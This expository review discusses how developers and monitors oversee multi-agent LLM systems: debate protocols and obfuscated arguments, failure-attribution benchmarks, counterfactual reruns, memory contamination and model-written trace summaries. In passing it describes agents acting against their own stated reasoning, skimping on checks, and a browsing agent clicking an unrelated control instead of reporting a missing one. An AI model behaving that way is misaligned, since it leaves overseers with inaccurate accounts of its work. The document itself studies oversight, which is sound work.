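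Prover-estimator debate itself has done worse so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, mainly one with a billion parameters, to play prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate from a slightly larger model, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

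Guan and Hou think the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale, though they do not regard it as a refutation of the theory. Their evidence that it is structural is thin. The biggest model they tried had 8 billion parameters and took four days to train for 120 rounds, their debates were shallow, and the stand-in judges gave noisy rewards. The experiment does show that incentives that are good in theory may not be enough to make models learn the intended behaviour. Guan and Hou never gave the models arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol can cope with obfuscated arguments.

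## Can people find where a long run went wrong?

Even the debater who made an obfuscated argument may be unable to find its flaw, but most pipeline failures are more ordinary. A developer investigating one already knows that the run failed and may have a full record of it. If readable messages make a system transparent, the developer should be able to identify which agent caused the failure and at which step, a task researchers call failure attribution.

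The best results from 2026 are much better at identifying which agent caused a failure than which step did. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave 12 models records of failed runs from Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 much longer failed runs and also compared how two people labelled the same run.

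| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs (9 steps on average), best model | 67% | 52% |
| Who&When, longer runs (29 steps), best model | 82% | 39% |
| LongRCA Bench (156 steps), best method | 51% | 24% |
| LongRCA Bench, how often two people agreed | 66% | 40% |

The model that was best at identifying the agent at fault was not always the best at finding the step where the error occurred. The percentages for the longer Who&When runs are consistent with a test of only 28 runs, so they are a poor basis for ranking models. They still suggest a large improvement since 2025, when GPT-4o found the right step in at most 9% of the longer runs and some methods did worse than random guessing on the short ones.

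The method that did best on LongRCA Bench first has a model summarise the run in segments and pick out suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps, along with any recorded instruction the agent was following. The model then decides whether the agent introduced the error or carried out an instruction that already contained it. The 24% figure is for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With four other models on a subset of 200 runs, the method found the exact step at most 31.5% of the time.

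The last row matters most for transparency. The annotators were computer science students who had the task, the complete history and the official result. They chose different steps in 60% of the comparisons, and in 38% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Mach.ine accuracy could exceed the annotators' agreement rate, because two experts later settled the disagreements and the team dropped the cases that stayed ambiguous. But the disagreement suggests that a careful reader with the whole record often can't confidently identify the step where a run went wrong.

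### Agreeing on the kind of failure

People find it easier to agree on what kind of failure occurred than on where it occurred. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts read 150 traces that averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The experts had no fixed list of failures to look for, so they described what they saw, compared cases and grouped them into kinds. This took each expert over 20 hours.

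Three annotators then labelled 15 traces, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. By the end, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This process produced MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 model used the list to label 1,642 traces from seven systems.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
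|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps; not noticing that the task is finished; ignoring the task's requirements |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning; drifting off the task; guessing instead of asking |
| Checking | 24% | Checking wrongly; checking too little; stopping too early |

The share of failures attributed to coordination depends on what counts as coordination. The largest kind in that category, a mismatch between reasoning and action, makes up 13.2% of all failures and can happen inside a single agent. Without it, coordination accounts for about 19%. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old, so the shares may be different today.

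A label for the type of failure can help a developer even if it doesn't show exactly where the run went wrong. In ChatDev, a system of agents that imitates a software company, one agent would end a conversation before the chief executive agent had agreed. Giving the chief executive the last word raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6%. In both cases, the researchers tested whether the diagnosis was useful by changing the system and running it again.

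Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that failures of checking were also common in the successful runs that Cemri and colleagues studied. Labeling a careless check in a failed run would therefore not be enough to show that it caused the failure.

Some failures also have no faulty step to find. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams whose members keep private contexts, and one failure it lists is that a member has a useful ability the rest of the team never discovers. Every message in such a run could be accurate and sensible. The team fails because nobody asked about the ability, and someone reading the messages would have to know it existed to notice the omission.

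### Which step deserves the blame?

A traditional program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can carry on long after a mistake while other agents build on its work. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding which of the many steps counts as the one where the run went wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. They assume that everything before the mistake stays the same and that later steps adjust to the correction. If several mistakes meet this condition, they blame the earliest. Their three experts applied the rule by reading the logs and judging what a correction would have done. The experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

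One run in LongRCA Bench shows why it can be hard to choose the step where a run went wrong. A group of agents planned a trip, and the accommodation agent recorded nightly prices as if they covered both nights. The mistake remained through the planning and several checks, even though one check corrected a different error in the budget for food and activities. The annotators blamed the accommodation agent and chose step 73, the first of five steps that recorded a wrong price.

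Suppose, with invented prices, that the chosen place costs 180 dollars a night, everything else costs 700, and the budget is 1,000. The agents believe that the trip costs 880 dollars, but it really costs 1,060. Any of these changes would have saved the run:

| Change | Real cost of the trip | Is the price mistake gone? |
|---|---|---|
| The accommodation agent records 360 dollars, so the planner picks a place at 120 a night | 940 | Yes |
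| The checker notices that the price is for one night, and the planner picks the cheaper place | 940 | Yes |
| The planner leaves out an 80-dollar excursion | 980 | No |

The accommodation agent is at fault if we blame the earliest mistake. A developer might still prefer to repair the checker, which could then catch the same mistake from other agents. The third change fixes this run by luck, and the next trip would probably go over budget again.

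Even the exact step is debatable, because the agents didn't record the place they eventually chose until step 74. Correcting the record at step 73 would have left that place's recorded price unchanged unless the agent then corrected the other records too.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a different rule, attributing the failure to the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. The accommodation agent's mistake does not qualify, because a later check could still have caught it. The failure became inevitable only when the agents had no more chances to change the plan. This rule therefore identifies the last missed chance to fix the error, which may come a hundred steps after the original mistake that the other rule identifies.

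Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have no single correct attribution. They asked three people with at least five years of relevant experience to mark every step in 289 runs that they thought had led to failure. Of the marked steps, 56.1% were marked by only one person and 16.2% by all three. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of a good strategy. For instance, one person might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code.

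In and colleagues conclude that language models looked bad at failure attribution mainly because earlier tests accepted only one answer. A review by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *DoVer* gives this some support. They checked 29 of the Who&When labels and found 14 uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with 7% of the uncertain labels and 53% of the others. The uncertain labels lowered its score, but it also missed about half of the clear cases. Neither percentage is precise, because there were only 14 uncertain cases and 15 clear ones.

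### Rerunning from an altered step

If a developer can restart a run from the middle, nobody has to imagine what a correction would have done. Ma and colleagues built DoVer to do this automatically:

1. It divides the record of a failed run into separate attempts, each of which begins with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, a language model suggests which step went wrong and why.
3. The model writes a correction, either to the plan or to an instruction that the lead agent gave another agent.
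4. The system keeps everything before that step, applies the correction and runs the rest again.

One run had four attempts. In the second, the lead agent told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. It is hard to tell from the record alone whether the bad instruction or the bad response caused that attempt to fail.

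A developer could rerun the task once with a valid instruction from the lead agent, and once with the original instruction but with the browsing agent reporting that the control is missing. If only the first rerun succeeds, the instruction is the better place for a repair. If both succeed, either change is sufficient, and the developer has to choose on other grounds, such as which change would prevent more failures.

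DoVer turned 18% of failed runs into successes on one set of tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems run with a different agent system. It confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suggested explanations and left the rest undecided. It changes only what the lead agent plans and says, so it may never fix a failure that occurs because the browsing agent has no tool for searching within a page.

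A successful rerun is good evidence that the change helped in that situation, but weaker evidence that the suspected mistake caused the original failure, because the new instruction may contain extra help. The excursion in the trip example is an extreme case, where the run succeeds with the mistake still in place. Some reruns without the change are also necessary, since an agent may succeed on a second try by chance.

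Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to change what an agent sees of its history. The right-hand column applies them to the trip:

| Change to the history | In the trip example |
|---|---|
| Repair the error | Replace the nightly prices with totals for two nights |
| Keep the words but change their source | Present the same wrong price as the output of a tool |
| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Replace the price records with unrelated ones |
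| Plant an error | Put the wrong price into a run that had the right one |

The second change can have a large effect. In one experiment they cite, researchers took false claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. The model then openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Someone who read only the content of a message would miss this effect.

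Researchers used the fourth change to build a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), they planted a single error in a successful run and kept the altered run only if it failed. This gave them 12,326 failures with a tested cause. But these runs average only 7.5 steps, and a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent makes on its own. The benchmark is therefore more useful for testing attribution methods than for learning which errors are common.

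A rerun must also start from the same situation as the original. A model's environment may be random, as well as its answers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed, using a fixed set of actions in place of a language model. Five restored copies of each state behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

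The saved states omitted the current position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. A developer would have missed the problem by comparing the copies only with one another, or by checking the final scores, which were the same every time.

### Causes in earlier runs

Finding the cause is harder when agents keep memories or share files, because it may lie outside the run that failed. Suppose the accommodation agent saves a note that "prices on this site cover the whole stay". A month later, another agent reads the note while planning a different trip and makes the same mistake. The second trace contains the note, but not the misunderstanding that produced it. Because it was reasonable to rely on the note, the second agent may not seem to have made a mistake.

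To find where this failure began, a developer needs the earlier trace and a record of which run wrote the note. To find how far the mistake has spread, the developer also needs to know which other runs read the note. If ten agents have already copied it into their memories, deleting the original will not correct the copies.

Inherited work can cause a large share of failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers restored a correct copy of the code before each one, and 36.5% when they had to continue from the code that earlier attempts had left behind. The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures. Someone who read only the trace of one of those failures might well blame the agent working at the time.

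Remembered behaviour can also have a strong effect. In a repeated game where players choose whether to cooperate, one model cooperated 6.9% of the time. Researchers then replaced all but two of the 80 rounds in its history with invented records of cooperation, and the model cooperated 97.4% of the time. The effect was smaller for weaker models. This experiment, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp also cite, did not change the model or the rules of the game.

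Najarro and colleagues see an advantage in keeping memory in files that people can read and edit. Someone can remove a note, replay the run and measure the difference. This would be much harder with something a model learned in training.

However, editing the note may not be enough. If a false note led an agent to delete a file, removing the note before a rerun does not bring the file back. The agent would then have a correct history but damaged files, a combination that could not have arisen naturally. To measure the note's full effect, the developer has to restart from before any agent acted on it, or restore the files as well.

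A similar question arises when an agent runs out of room in its context and replaces its history with a summary. In one study, researchers resumed runs from 590 such points, continuing from each point three to five times with the new summary and three to five times with a fuller history. This comparison isolates the summary's effect better than reading the summary would. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the researchers rebuilt each situation by repeating the recorded actions and did not measure whether it matched the original.

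### Models that summarise traces

People who study long runs increasingly use models to summarise them. The LongRCA annotators had summaries from a DeepSeek model to help them navigate the runs. The summaries were supposed to report what the agents did without judging what had gone wrong, and the annotators had to base every label and explanation on the original record.

A summary can be accurate and still leave out the cause. For the trip, it might say that the accommodation agent recorded five places to stay and their prices. A reader would then have no reason to ask whether the prices were for one night or two. Automated attribution can also miss the cause. In tests of the LongRCA method, the model did not always choose the faulty step, even when it was among the retrieved evidence.

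Models that label traces also miss failures. When Cemri and colleagues tested o1 against human experts, with worked examples in its prompt, it found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had marked about 83% of the failures it reported. Its overall accuracy was higher, at 94%, mainly because most of the 14 kinds of failure are absent from most traces. Without the examples, o1 found 62% of the failures the experts had marked. Newer models are probably better at this, but a developer would need to run the same kind of comparison to know how much better.

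A model's internal activations may contain information about a failure that is missing from its output. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. On the short Who&When runs, the classifier identified the faulty step 47.6% of the time, while the model's answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark and may have learned where the annotators tended to place the blame. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's summary as a complete account of the information it has extracted.

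Comparing summaries from several models is useful, but someone still needs to look at the original. In and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to combine their annotators' explanations, then repeated the work with two other models and found that their results hardly changed. All three models could still have left out the same point. A developer can test for this by planting a known error in a successful run and checking whether the error appears in the summary. Reading a random sample of the traces that the model did not flag would help find errors that nobody thought to plant.

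Automated readers can be more dependable across many runs than on a single run. On the longer runs in Who&When, all three of the original methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, although they usually chose the wrong step in an individual run. A developer can use this result to decide which agent to work on first, but it isn't enough to explain a particular failure to the person it affected.
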